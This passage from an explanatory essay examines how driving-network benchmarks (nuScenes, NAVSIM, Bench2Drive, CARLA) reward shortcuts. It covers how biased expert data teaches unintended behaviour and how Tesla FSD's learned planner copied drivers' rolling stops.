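Planner B uses the road ahead to plan its path. Its error on bends is 1.9 metres, half that of planner A, but it is slightly worse at estimating speed on the straights, where its error is 0.52 metres. Its score is 0.87 × 0.52 + 0.13 × 1.9, which is also 0.70 metres. If half the clips were bends, the scores would differ clearly, at 2.02 metres for A and 1.21 for B.

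Something similar happened in the real data. When Li and colleagues blanked the cameras of the version of VAD without ego status, its curb collision rate in turns nearly doubled, from 9.1% to 17.6%. On straight roads the rate fell from 3.1% to 1.7%, because the network now drove straight ahead more cautiously, and the average stayed at 3.8%.

An average like this can also lead a developer to undo an improvement. Li's team built a simple camera-based planner and then trained it to detect lane markings and road edges as well. Its L2 error, the usual score, rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its curb collision rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, and its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%.

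The training recordings had the same imbalance as the test. Zhai and colleagues found that in nearly 70% of the training data the car's heading changed by less than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Training on such data encourages a network to use ego status as a shortcut, and the shortcut also works on similar test data. More recordings from the same routes would have made the score more precise but would not have revealed the shortcut.

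Three simple checks exposed the fault without new recordings: scoring turns separately, blanking an input, and training a network that lacks the information supposedly being tested. If a planner without cameras does as well as one with them, the test isn't measuring vision. That result doesn't prove that the full system ignores its cameras, so the experiment with blank images was also needed.

### NAVSIM: removing the easy scenes

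*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test that still uses real recordings but changes the scenes and the scoring. It draws on 120 hours of driving from another dataset. It excludes scenes in which continuing at constant speed and heading scored above 80%, as well as scenes in which the human driver scored below 80%, which often had faulty labels. This filtering lowered the constant-speed rule's score from 79% to 22% and raised the human drivers' score from 91% to 95%.

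The network plans four seconds of driving from one recorded moment. A program then moves a simulated car along the plan on a map, while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The score for each scene is

score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12

N is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object, and 1 otherwise. D is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise. T measures whether the car keeps a safe distance in time from others, C measures comfort, and P measures progress along the route. A plan in which the car hits a pedestrian scores zero. A safe and comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or 92%, however far it is from the human's path.

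In this test, a small network given only speed, acceleration and a command scored 65.6, while systems with sensors scored between 83 and 84. Sensor data now made a clear difference, although 65.6 is still a high score for a planner without it. UniAD scored 83.4, slightly less than TransFuser, a much simpler system that trained for one day on one graphics processor.

NAVSIM still doesn't let a network's mistakes affect what it sees next. By 2026 this had become a serious limitation, because the best networks scored close to humans. DrivoR, described in *Driving on Registers* (2026), scored 93.7, against 94.6 for human drivers. In November 2026, *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al.) tested leading systems on 269 turns in three closed-loop simulators built from real recordings. Four of the systems had planned between 86% and 95% of NAVSIM's turns successfully, but they completed between 9% and 68% of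 the turns in the simulators, even though the rules there were more lenient. DrivoR completed 13% in one simulator, 38% in another and 54% in the third.

Small errors of direction were often enough to cause a failure. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, three systems failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise completed, though only when the car was rotated to one particular side. NAVSIM starts from positions that a human driver reached, so the network never has to recover from its own errors. Some of the gap may come from the simulators, since systems did best in the simulator their developers had worked with. But the recorded human drives passed between 88% and 100% of the turns, and the team found that flaws in the simulated images did not explain the failures.

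### Bench2Drive: letting the network drive

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) responded to the weaknesses of the nuScenes scores with a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. Each of its 220 routes is about 150 metres long and contains one difficult situation. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. The penalty for hitting a vehicle is 0.6, so a car that finishes the route after one such collision scores 60.

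*nuCarla* (2025) reports that versions of UniAD and VAD trained on simulator data completed only 16.36% and 15.00% of the routes without a fault. *ReAL-AD* (2025) reports that Zhai's network without cameras completed none and had a driving score of about 18, compared with 46 for UniAD and 42 for VAD. Closed-loop driving thus showed a difference between systems that nuScenes had ranked as roughly equal.

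But closed-loop tests have faults too. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues found in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) that Bench2Drive's software sometimes overrode the network's steering and steered towards the next point on the route. When they disabled this and repeated the test on a common subset of ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed. A program that used no sensors, drove at 5 metres a second and steered towards the next route point scored 48.57. Ten routes are too few for precise comparisons, but UniAD's drop is very large.

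They also found that the comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight systems, the two had a correlation of 0.97. The Huawei-led system that moved its training paths to the lane centre may therefore have scored low on comfort partly because it got stuck less often.

Bench2Drive can also omit the same situations that the training data omits. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, note that CARLA tests usually reuse the kinds of situation that appear in training. They built 100 pairs of routes, identical except for one change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The change lowered the success rates of seven systems by an average of 22.8%. *MOVER* (2026) reports a driving score of 96.61 on the original routes, with 90% completed successfully, so Bench2Drive has little room left to distinguish the best systems.

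### Old scores in new papers

Researchers have continued to report nuScenes scores. In 2025 *ReAL-AD* presented an average L2 error of 0.48 metres and a collision rate of 0.15% as improvements over earlier systems, and also reported closed-loop results. *BEVLM* (2026) reports that it reduced VAD's error from 0.82 to 0.74 metres, but acknowledges that such tests provide little information about real driving and that the nuScenes car mostly goes straight. *CLEAR* (2026) reports nuScenes errors and collisions alongside its closed-loop scores. *CodeWAM* (November 2026) still gives the L2 error, but states that this error measures agreement with the recording, not driving quality.

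A survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, lists 12 recent systems with nuScenes errors between 0.19 and 0.44 metres. Nine of them have larger errors than Zhai's network, which uses no cameras and has an error of 0.29 metres. Differences in scoring and in the use of ego status make the comparison rough, but it shows that we can learn little about a system with cameras from an error in this range.

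Some papers have changed the test instead of only adding a warning. *PrismAD* (2026) reports results on a turns-only subset of nuScenes and on a closed-loop test of collision avoidance. Selecting turns removes the imbalance, but the test on that subset is still open-loop.

### The case for testing on recordings

Open-loop tests have practical advantages for debugging. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that a closed-loop test in CARLA takes hours per system and its results vary between runs. NAVSIM gives the same plan the same score every time. A developer who has corrected some labels can therefore run the old and new networks on the same clips and see which plans changed. Open-loop tests also use real images, which contain none of the simulator distortions that PilotNet learned to follow.

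The quality of an open-loop test depends heavily on its scenes and scoring. Wang and colleagues compared published results from several systems and measured how closely different scores agreed in ranking them. The rank correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores was 0.90 across eight systems, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between L2 error and a version of the Bench2Drive score was −0.36 across seven systems, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but L2 error clearly ranked these seven poorly. UniAD had the smallest error and the second-worst driving score.

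NAVSIM's ranking was not perfect either. A cautious system called SafeDrive came third of eight there but fifth on Bench2Drive, a difference that Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

Even the L2 error can be useful when the recordings are varied enough. *DriveE2E* tested five systems on traffic with a wider range of manoeuvres than nuScenes. Zhai's network without cameras had the largest error of the five and drove worst in closed loop, while UniAD and VAD did well in both tests. This suggests that much of the trouble with nuScenes came from its easy clips. Researchers still need to let the network drive, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting claims with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

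## The CARLA simulator: unintended lessons from an expert program its developers wrote

Researchers who train on nuScenes have to take its recordings as they are, but they can make their own in CARLA, the free simulator on which Bench2Drive runs. They write an expert program, let it drive through simulated towns and save the simulated sensor data. The simulator holds the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so it can produce most labels automatically. If the researchers find faults in the data, they can change the program and generate everything again. They can also read the program's code to find out why it braked, which is impossible with a human driver.

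Networks trained on such recordings have repeatedly learned things nobody intended, even though this setup should make data faults unusually easy to find and correct. A group at the University of Tübingen has spent several years working out why.

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, used an expert with simple rules. It follows the middle of the lane at 29 km/h, slows to 18 km/h in junctions and to 7 km/h when a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, and stops for red lights, stop signs and predicted collisions. To keep its distance from traffic, it checks whether anyone is inside the space it would need for a full stop, which it estimates as

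d = ½ · (3.6s / 10)² + 2.5

where s is the speed in metres per second and d is in metres. At 8 metres a second (29 km/h), d is 6.6 metres. The team kept only the drives in which the expert finished its route without an offence, so the network had no obviously bad driving to copy.

### Steering towards the next route point

A network also needs directions. In CARLA these are usually target points, coordinates in the middle of the lane that mark the route, and in this study they were about 30 metres apart on average. Networks that received them rarely strayed from the route. This was surprising because most had trained on fixed recordings of a nearly perfect driver, without shifted images like ALVINN's to teach them to recover from drift.

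To find out why, Jaeger and colleagues trained versions of TransFuser, a network that combines a camera with a lidar. Some versions received the next target point, and others received only a command such as "turn right". The team tested all the versions in towns that were not in the training data. A departure here means a wrong turn or straying more than 30 metres from the lane.

| Directions | Driving score | Route completed | Departures per km |
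|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 32 | 56% | 0.86 |
| Command, trained with shifted and rotated views | 35 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Target point | 39 | 84% | 0.00 |

The driving scores varied by up to 9 points between training runs, so those differences mean little. The difference in route completion is much larger and also appeared in a simpler network called AIM. It completed 50% of the route with commands and 86% with target points.

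The team then forced the car out of its lane. The networks with target points planned a path straight to the nearest one and so returned the car to the middle of the lane. The network with commands got stuck when the team put the car on the pavement. In the recordings, the expert's path passed through every target point, so heading for the point was nearly always right. On the test routes, the expert steered towards the target point's side 93% of the time.

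This shortcut corrects drift every 30 metres or so, but it fails when the next point is around a corner. Suppose a junction is 15 metres ahead and the target point is 15 metres along the road to the left. The straight line to it leaves the lane at 45 degrees and cuts across the oncoming lane. Jaeger and colleagues observed this kind of error when TransFuser and another leading network, TCP, drove at night in an unfamiliar town.

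TransFuser had the information to avoid the mistake, because it was also trained to draw a map of the road, and that map was fairly accurate even where the planned path left the lane. But before planning, the network averaged an 8-by-8 grid of information about its surroundings into a single list of numbers, which discarded most of the detail about where things were. This left the target point as the planning part's clearest indication of position.

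Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which can draw on each grid cell separately. Collisions with fixed objects such as poles fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and the driving score rose from 39 to 43. Adding shifted and rotated camera views to the training data reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre and raised the score to 49. The simulator rendered the views with a second camera, placed up to a metre to the side and turned by up to 5 degrees, so they had none of the distortions that caused errors in PilotNet.

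### Blending "stop" and "go"

A different problem was that TransFuser produced every speed from 0 to 29 km/h, although the expert had only four target speeds. The network output a list of the car's positions at quarter-second intervals, and the spacing between them determined the car's speed.

The cause was conflicting labels for similar situations. At a green light, for example, the expert continues if the light stays green and brakes if it changes. The training measured the absolute difference between prediction and label, so if each happens half the time, every predicted speed from 0 to 29 km/h has the same average error, 14.5 km/h. Nothing in the training favours either of the expert's actual choices, and the network settles somewhere in between.

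To isolate the effect, the team had the network predict the path and the speed separately. It now predicted the path as points at fixed distances along the road, and gave a probability for each of the four speeds. The team compared choosing the most probable speed with taking an average weighted by the probabilities. If the network gives 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to stopping, the first method gives 29 km/h and the second gives 17 km/h.

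| Output | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles per km |
|---|---|---|
| Timed positions | 49 | 0.70 |
| Path and most probable speed | 40 | 1.25 |
| Path and weighted average speed | 50 | 0.83 |

The unintended blending had prevented collisions by slowing the car when the network was uncertain. In one case, a cyclist cut in front of the car, which avoided a collision only because it had already slowed down. The team kept the weighted average, which explicitly produces the same slowing and lets engineers see how uncertain the network is.

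Blending the expert's options can still give a bad plan, since half speed can be wrong when both stopping and continuing would be safe. A diffusion planner starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into one plausible plan, so it can produce one of the expert's options rather than a blend. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues compared a diffusion planner with one that gives a single best estimate. When the planners output timed positions, diffusion reduced collisions with road users and violations of lights and stop signs from 0.51 to 0.39 per route. When they output path and speed separately, the reduction was only from 0.45 to 0.42. The advantage grew with more data, as the single-estimate planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes while the diffusion planner kept improving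 at the same rate up to the largest set they tried.

### A stop sign hidden by the car

Jaeger and colleagues' finished network, TransFuser++, scored 70 in the unfamiliar towns, compared with 39 for the version they started from and 94 for the expert. Pre-training the network to recognise its surroundings raised the score from 50 to 54, training on three times as much data raised it to 60, and a few lines of ordinary code raised it to 70.

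In CARLA, a car has to stop on a marking painted on the road. The camera was at the back of the roof, so the car's body hid the marking once the car was on top of it. The network often detected the stop sign, slowed down, and then drove on as the marking disappeared. The expert did not have this problem because it read the stop's location from the simulator. The team added a rule that remembered the last detected stop sign and braked for it, which cut violations from 1.35 to 0.26 per kilometre.

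When they also trained the network on the test towns, it scored 90, so most of the remaining gap to the expert came from the towns being unfamiliar.

### Braking later made the expert a better teacher

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues kept TransFuser++ almost unchanged and studied its training data. They used a newer expert, PDM-Lite, which could handle 38 kinds of difficult situation. It predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds and brakes if its own path would cross theirs.

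By default, PDM-Lite slowed down for a pedestrian who was about to step out from behind a parked vehicle, even when the person was barely visible to the camera. This is good driving, but it gave a network learning from the recordings little visible reason to brake. The team adjusted PDM-Lite to brake later and harder, stopping about 4 metres from the pedestrian, who was by then in plain view. Networks trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians. The expert's own rate of hitting pedestrians did not change, so testing the expert would not have shown which version was better to learn from.

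The team also tested two simple rules for deciding which images matter most. One gave target speeds with more examples a lower weight, similar to the scheme Hawke and colleagues had found effective for steering angles. Stopping was the most common speed and received a weight of 0.29, compared with 4.76 for 16 metres a second, so an error on a stopping image counted about a sixteenth as much. Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85, and results varied by no more than a point between training runs.

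Zimmerlin and colleagues explain that cars stop in very different situations. Thousands of images of a car waiting at a red light are redundant, but the few of a car braking for a pedestrian are among the most important in the data. Weighting images by their label alone reduces the influence of both.

The other rule kept every image in which the target speed had changed by more than 0.1 metres a second since the previous image, or the direction to at least one point on the path had changed by more than half a degree, plus a random 14% of the rest. This removed 49% of the data, and the team trained for twice as many passes to compensate. The score on CARLA's official test rose from 5.2 to 5.6. Identical systems could differ by more than a point on that test, so the result shows only that the discarded images were not needed.

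Scores this low partly reflect a flaw in the test. Because the penalties for offences multiply, a car that keeps driving on a long route can lose more than it gains. If a car completes a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, and the offences in each kilometre multiply its score by I, the expected score is about

100 · x · I^(L·x)

Infractions multiplied TransFuser++'s score by about 0.43 for each kilometre it drove. On a 10.3-kilometre route, its expected score was 0.02 if it completed the route and 4.2 if it stopped after 1.2 kilometres. Zimmerlin and colleagues therefore programmed their car to stop early, and proposed a score without this incentive.

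### Reactions to things the cameras cannot show

The pedestrian result is one example of a general problem, which is that the expert acts on the full state of the simulator while the network receives only sensor data. Suppose the expert passes a parked van 100 times and brakes in the 10 cases where a pedestrian is hidden behind it. If the images look alike, the network can at best learn to slow down slightly every time. If the 10 cases happen to share a visible detail, such as a particular arrangement of parked cars, the network can learn to brake for that instead.

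The mismatch can also leave a gap in the data. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a night scene in which the headlights revealed a pedestrian only a few images before the car hit the person. The expert would have braked earlier, while the pedestrian was still in darkness. The recordings therefore probably contained no example of a car moving at speed with a pedestrian suddenly lit up in front of it, and the network had not learned to brake in that situation.

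In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rewrote PDM-Lite to remove such advantages. The new expert ignores pedestrians and vehicles that the network's cameras could not see given the weather and time of day, and responds only to traffic lights in view. The old expert knew every car's exact speed and could pass other cars with very little room. The new one brakes for nearby visible hazards even when it predicts no collision, leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning, and drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain.

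The team then trained the same network on the revised expert's driving, using the same amount of data from the same places. On 36 routes of about 2 kilometres each, the network's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On Bench2Drive's much shorter routes, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The two experts scored almost equally on both tests. Since only the expert had changed, this is strong evidence that the original expert's extra knowledge had been harming the network. The experiment doesn't show how much each change to the expert contributed, and some changes, such as driving more slowly at night, might help any network.

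The expert also had more information about the route. It followed a dense line of points, while the network received one target point at a time. When that point was in the next lane, the network steered sharply towards it even if traffic was in the way. The shortcut that Jaeger and colleagues had found persisted despite the transformer decoder.

Nguyen and colleagues traced part of the problem to a small component at the end of the network, which adjusted the planned path to fit the target point. They removed it and supplied the target point earlier, with the sensor data. The score on the longer routes rose from 34.1 to 40.7. Supplying the previous, current and next target points raised it to 42.1, but this gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. Zimmerlin and colleagues had earlier given the old design two target points, and its score fell from 85 to 82, so extra target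 points alone were not enough.

The change made the car leave its route more often, because it no longer snapped back to the target points after drifting. With more data, a larger network and added radar, the final version scored 62 on the longer routes, compared with 73 for the expert. On Bench2Drive it scored 95.2 to the expert's 96.8, but completed only 86.8% of the routes without a fault, compared with 96.6% for the expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the limits of behaviour cloning, including compounding errors.

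### An expert that never varies

Some shortcuts remain even when the network receives the same exact positions as the expert. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner on lists of objects instead of camera images, which let them move a car or delete a traffic cone and see how the plan changed.

PDM-Lite pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in its recordings a car that has begun to turn out always has a clear road. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested a planner trained on these recordings by rotating its car 10 to 15 degrees while oncoming traffic still blocked the way. The planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, because the planner had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear.

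Another shortcut came from CARLA's scripted events. In one, a parked car pulls out in front of the approaching car, and the parked cars always stand in the same recognisable arrangement. The planner learned to brake before the parked car moved. But the timing of the event depends on the approaching car's speed, so braking early delayed it and created a situation that was missing from the recordings. Once the planner's car was within 6 metres of the still-parked car, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h. Including the car's own speed in the input might have helped, but the researchers had left it out because it did more harm through causal confusion.

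The planner also recognised roadworks only by their cones. In *Fail2Drive*, the 2026 test with paired routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign in place. The planner's combined score for driving and success rate fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ relied on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. All the roadworks in CARLA's standard scenarios look much the same, so the networks never had to learn that a car should avoid anything solid in its lane. They did better when they only had to slow down, for instance for an animal in place of a pedestrian. In those tests, the combined score of the four best systems fell by an average of only 7%.

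### What an inspection of the data could have found

Some faults in CARLA training data can be seen by drawing the labeled boxes on the recorded images. Holtz and colleagues found that the published Bench2Drive training data had labels for parked vehicles in only two towns, and that many boxes around pedestrians and traffic signs were in the wrong place. A network trained on this data could learn to separate parked cars from moving ones instead of detecting both. The expert's code and the route files were not public, so Holtz and colleagues could not regenerate the data to correct it and collected their own with PDM-Lite.

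In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, the training images included route markers that the simulator had drawn on the road for debugging. The developer had balanced the recordings between left turns, right turns and straight driving, but 89% of the training examples still showed straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn mostly shows the road before and after it.

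Early braking for hidden pedestrians was also detectable in advance. A person, or a program in the simulator, could check whether the cause of each braking event was in view. The lack of variety in roadworks and overtaking was measurable too. But someone first had to suspect each problem, because every recording showed a competent drive.

The target-point shortcut was harder to predict from the data. The expert's path was supposed to pass through the points, so seeing it do so would not have revealed a problem. How strongly a network relied on the points also depended on its design, since the transformer decoder halved collisions with fixed objects when trained on the same recordings. The corner-cutting and the benefit of blended speeds became apparent only when the network drove. Researchers found the overtaking shortcut by altering the input of a trained network.

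Holtz and colleagues describe a flaw in their planner that its prediction errors did not reveal. The planner seemed to rely on irrelevant details far from the car, so they restricted its view to the area nearer the road ahead and compressed what remained. It then completed 57% of Bench2Drive routes without a fault, up from 36%, though its average prediction error on recordings barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

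### How far the findings apply to real roads

The methods apply to real driving better than the numbers do. The cars in the 2023 study drove below 35 km/h in lanes without obstacles, and CARLA's target points are accurately mapped. On a real road, an error in the map or in the car's estimate of its own position would shift the target point, and a network that steers towards it would steer to the wrong place. Real roadworks and parked cars also vary far more than CARLA's, so networks trained on real recordings may not learn the same shortcuts.

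Holtz and colleagues also tested their planner on NAVSIM, which uses real recordings, and compressing the planner's view raised its score by only 1 point, from 85.6 to 86.6. Nguyen and colleagues raised their NAVSIM score from 85.4 to 86.4 by adding CARLA data to real training data. However, they used the simulated data only to teach the network to recognise its surroundings, and left out the expert's driving because it differed from human driving. This result therefore doesn't show whether their changes to the expert would help on real roads. Neither team tested its network in a real car.

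Human drivers can't see through a parked van, so training on their driving avoids the most extreme mismatch. But they may slow down because they hear a siren or know that a school is about to let out, and a camera records neither reason. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. They could remove the expert's extra knowledge by editing its code, but a company that trains on human driving has to choose among the recordings it has or ask its drivers to drive differently.

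## Tesla Full Self-Driving, 2022 to 2026: choosing which human habits to copy

Recordings of human drivers include illegal habits. One of the most common is the rolling stop, in which a driver slows down at a stop sign but doesn't fully stop. Tesla's cars first made rolling stops because programmers had written the behaviour into the software, and later because a network had learned it from customers' driving.

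The written version appeared in October 2020 in a test release of Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla described its conditions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The car could roll at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) through an all-way stop, a junction where traffic from every direction has to stop. It did so only if the function was on in the FSD settings, the car was already below that speed, the view was clear enough, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped fully.

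Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, then recalled the 53,822 cars that had the function and switched it off with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes related to the function. Its engineers had written the behaviour themselves, so they didn't have to search for its cause and could remove it without retraining anything.

A learned rolling stop has no such switch. The car slows to walking pace and continues because the drivers in the recordings did. To correct this, Tesla has to change the training or add code that overrides the network.

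A programmed rolling stop looks the same from outside as one learned from human drivers. In February 2023, a year after Tesla agreed to switch off its rolling-stop function, it recalled 362,758 vehicles with FSD. The reasons included incomplete stops and speeding (Fortune, 2023). Tesla had not yet released the learned planner to customers, so those faults probably did not come from copied human habits.

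### Grading customers like Uber drivers

Before Tesla adopted a learned planner, networks in its cars detected lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, and hand-written rules determined how the car responded. Walter Isaacson describes the change in his biography *Elon Musk*, in passages quoted by Greenspun (2023). Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff told Isaacson that the new planner also relied on a network that had learned from millions of examples of human driving. Teslarati describes a demonstration for Musk in which the planner used this network to steer around bins and debris, even where that meant breaking some rules.

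By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Shroff denied that the system would only be as good as an average driver, saying that Tesla used recordings of drivers only "when they handled a situation well". Workers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched and graded the videos. Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do".

The team found that the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, and that it worked very well after 1.5 million. People can grade that many, since 1.5 million clips at 30 seconds each take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

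Grading by the five-star standard should remove harsh braking and near misses, but it could easily keep bad habits that most considerate drivers share. Passengers tend to reward a smooth, prompt ride, and few would take away a star for common offences such as a gentle roll through an empty junction or driving 5 mph over the limit with the rest of the traffic.

Tesla ran into this problem at stop signs. In 2023 Musk and Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, filmed a drive in a Model S running version 12, the first version with a learned planner. According to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, the car slowed at one stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said only 0.5% of people fully stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. That figure depends on how a full stop is defined, since a car moving at 0.3 km/h looks stationary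 but has not strictly stopped.

Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. The car still rolled through this stop sign, so the training was not yet reliable. Musk also said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving.

Version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, and Musk said that version 12 had "basically none". Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla introduced the learned planner for city driving in 2024 and extended it to highways at the end of September that year.

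### Making 500 clips outweigh 99,500

Suppose that a company has 100,000 clips of cars at stop signs. At Tesla's rate of 0.5%, only 500 of them show a full stop. Suppose that the other 99,500 drivers cross the line at 8 km/h. One way to teach the network to stop is to count each full-stop clip w times, either by repeating it or by multiplying its error by w. The share of full stops in the training is then

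share = 500w / (500w + 99,500)

| Weight w of each full stop | Share of full stops | Average speed at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 7.96 km/h |
| 10 | 4.8% | 7.6 km/h |
| 100 | 33% | 5.3 km/h |
| 199 | 50% | 4 km/h |
| 1,791 | 90% | 0.8 km/h |

With a weight of 199, a network trained on squared error would cross the line at about 4 km/h, an average that no driver in the example chose. A network that picks the more probable of two options would keep rolling through until the weight exceeded 199, after which it would stop at the line.

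These averages also hide differences between junctions. People who stop fully often have a reason, such as a car crossing in front of them. Suppose that 10,000 of the clips show a crossing car and that 400 of the 500 full stops are among them. The other 90,000 clips show an empty junction, with only 100 full stops. A weight of 199 then gives these shares:

- with a crossing car: 400 × 199 / (400 × 199 + 9,600) = 89%
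- at an empty junction: 100 × 199 / (100 × 199 + 89,900) = 18%

The network would learn to stop for crossing cars rather than for the sign, so it would roll through empty junctions. A test that mostly included busy junctions would still show a large improvement.

An engineer who noticed this could raise the weight of full stops at empty junctions to 899, which would bring their share of the examples there to 50%. But those stops come from only 100 clips. If five of the drivers sat at the line for 20 seconds looking at their phones, the weighting would raise the share of those five clips from 0.006% to 2.5% of the empty-junction examples, and the car might begin to hesitate for no visible reason.

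Large weights also reduce the influence of everything else. If the whole training set has 10 million clips, stop-sign clips make up 1% of it. With a weight of 1,791, they would make up 9%, and all other driving would count about 8% less.

Deleting the 99,500 rolling clips avoids the extreme weights but leaves too few examples of stop signs. Engineers could instead keep the clips and relabel them with paths that end in a stop. NVIDIA's team did something similar when it replaced drivers' paths with the lane centre. However, the video still comes from a car that never stood still, so it doesn't show when to set off again. A network trained this way might stop correctly and then stay there, like the cars in CARLA that failed to restart.

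Speeding is even harder to filter out. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clips from one street, 600 with a clear road ahead and 400 in slow traffic. If the drivers in 540 of the clear-road clips exceed the limit, deleting those clips leaves 60 with a clear road and 400 in traffic. Clear-road clips fall from 60% of the data to 13%, and the network may learn to drive slowly even on an empty street.

### Choosing clips by software

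There are too many Teslas on the road for people to grade all their driving. Elluswamy (2025) told researchers in an October talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, that the fleet supplied 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store.

Elluswamy described several ways to select the most useful clips. Some recordings start when the car encounters a condition that engineers have specified. Small networks detect particular kinds of scene. Tesla also compares its driving network's predictions with what happened, and can keep the clips where the two differ.

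NVIDIA used the same comparison to find wrong labels, whereas Tesla uses it to find informative driving. If the network and the driver both roll through a stop sign, they agree, so the comparison doesn't flag the clip. A driver who stops fully would disagree with that network, so the software might well select that rare clip. But it would also select a clip of a driver who ran the stop sign at 50 km/h, so someone still has to decide which driver the network should copy.

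### The argument for learning values from drivers

Elluswamy said in the talk that Tesla had once preferred a modular system because it was much easier to debug. The company gave it up partly because "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, when a car approaches an obstacle, braking too early makes the ride slow, and braking late and hard makes it uncomfortable. The right balance depends on the speed and the situation. Programmers cannot easily write rules for this, but recordings of driving contain many examples of it.

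One of Elluswamy's videos showed a large puddle on a two-way road. A programmer would normally assign a high penalty to entering the oncoming lane, and would then have to specify how much worse that is than driving through a puddle. Tesla's car detected no oncoming traffic and drove round the puddle. In another video, the car waited for the last of several chickens to cross the road. When it met some geese standing still, it reversed and drove round them.

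Elluswamy also argued that in a modular system it is hard to pass a detector's uncertainty about an obstacle on to the planner.

In a post on X after the talk, Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems", a reference to the philosophical puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit. Elluswamy wrote that training on human data gives robots "values that are aligned with what humans value" (both quoted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*).

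The puddle is a good example for this argument because no traffic rule settles it and most people would agree on the answer. Stop signs, by contrast, have a short rule, and Tesla's 2020 function shows that programmers could even write a detailed exception to it. By Tesla's figure, 99.5% of drivers don't follow the rule strictly, yet many of them would probably want a robotaxi to stop at a crossing near their child's school. How people drive their own cars is therefore imperfect evidence of what they value.

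Drivers' recordings also represent some people's interests better than others'. A driver who passes close to a cyclist saves a few seconds, while the cyclist bears most of the risk. A network trained on these recordings will copy how drivers weigh their own time against the cyclist's safety, unless the people who choose the clips correct for it.

Companies that train driving systems on data still have to codify values. Musk's instruction to look for five-star driving was a vague rule, and a trigger that selects which clips to keep is also a rule. Chosen examples probably express how gently a car should brake better than a written rule does, but for a full stop or a speed limit, a written rule is more precise and easier to check. A company can combine the two, for instance by having a network plan the path while ordinary code caps the speed, but every override brings back some of the brittle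 rules that Tesla wanted to avoid.

Elluswamy's videos show that the system can handle these situations, but Tesla chose the examples, and they include no comparison with a rule-based planner.

### Asking one network for more than steering

Elluswamy also answered the objection that nobody can debug an end-to-end system. The car needs only steering and acceleration from the network, but engineers can prompt it for other outputs, including the three-dimensional space that objects occupy, traffic lights, signs and road edges. They can ask it in plain language why it made a decision. It can also build a three-dimensional model of the scene, which engineers can rotate to check whether the car kept clear of an obstacle.

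These outputs help narrow down a fault. If the car runs a red light and the network reports the light as green, engineers should look for bad or missing examples of that kind of light. If it reports the light as red, the fault is more likely in how the network learned to respond. This evidence is weaker than in a modular system, where the planner receives only the detector's output, because an end-to-end network's steering and acceleration may not depend on the reported light at all. TransFuser, for example, drew a fairly accurate map of the road in CARLA while planning a path that left the lane.

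Elluswamy considered testing the hardest problem, partly because good open-loop scores don't guarantee good driving. A random sample of fleet data is mostly dull highway driving, so Tesla builds a balanced set of test situations, a task he called "very tedious work".

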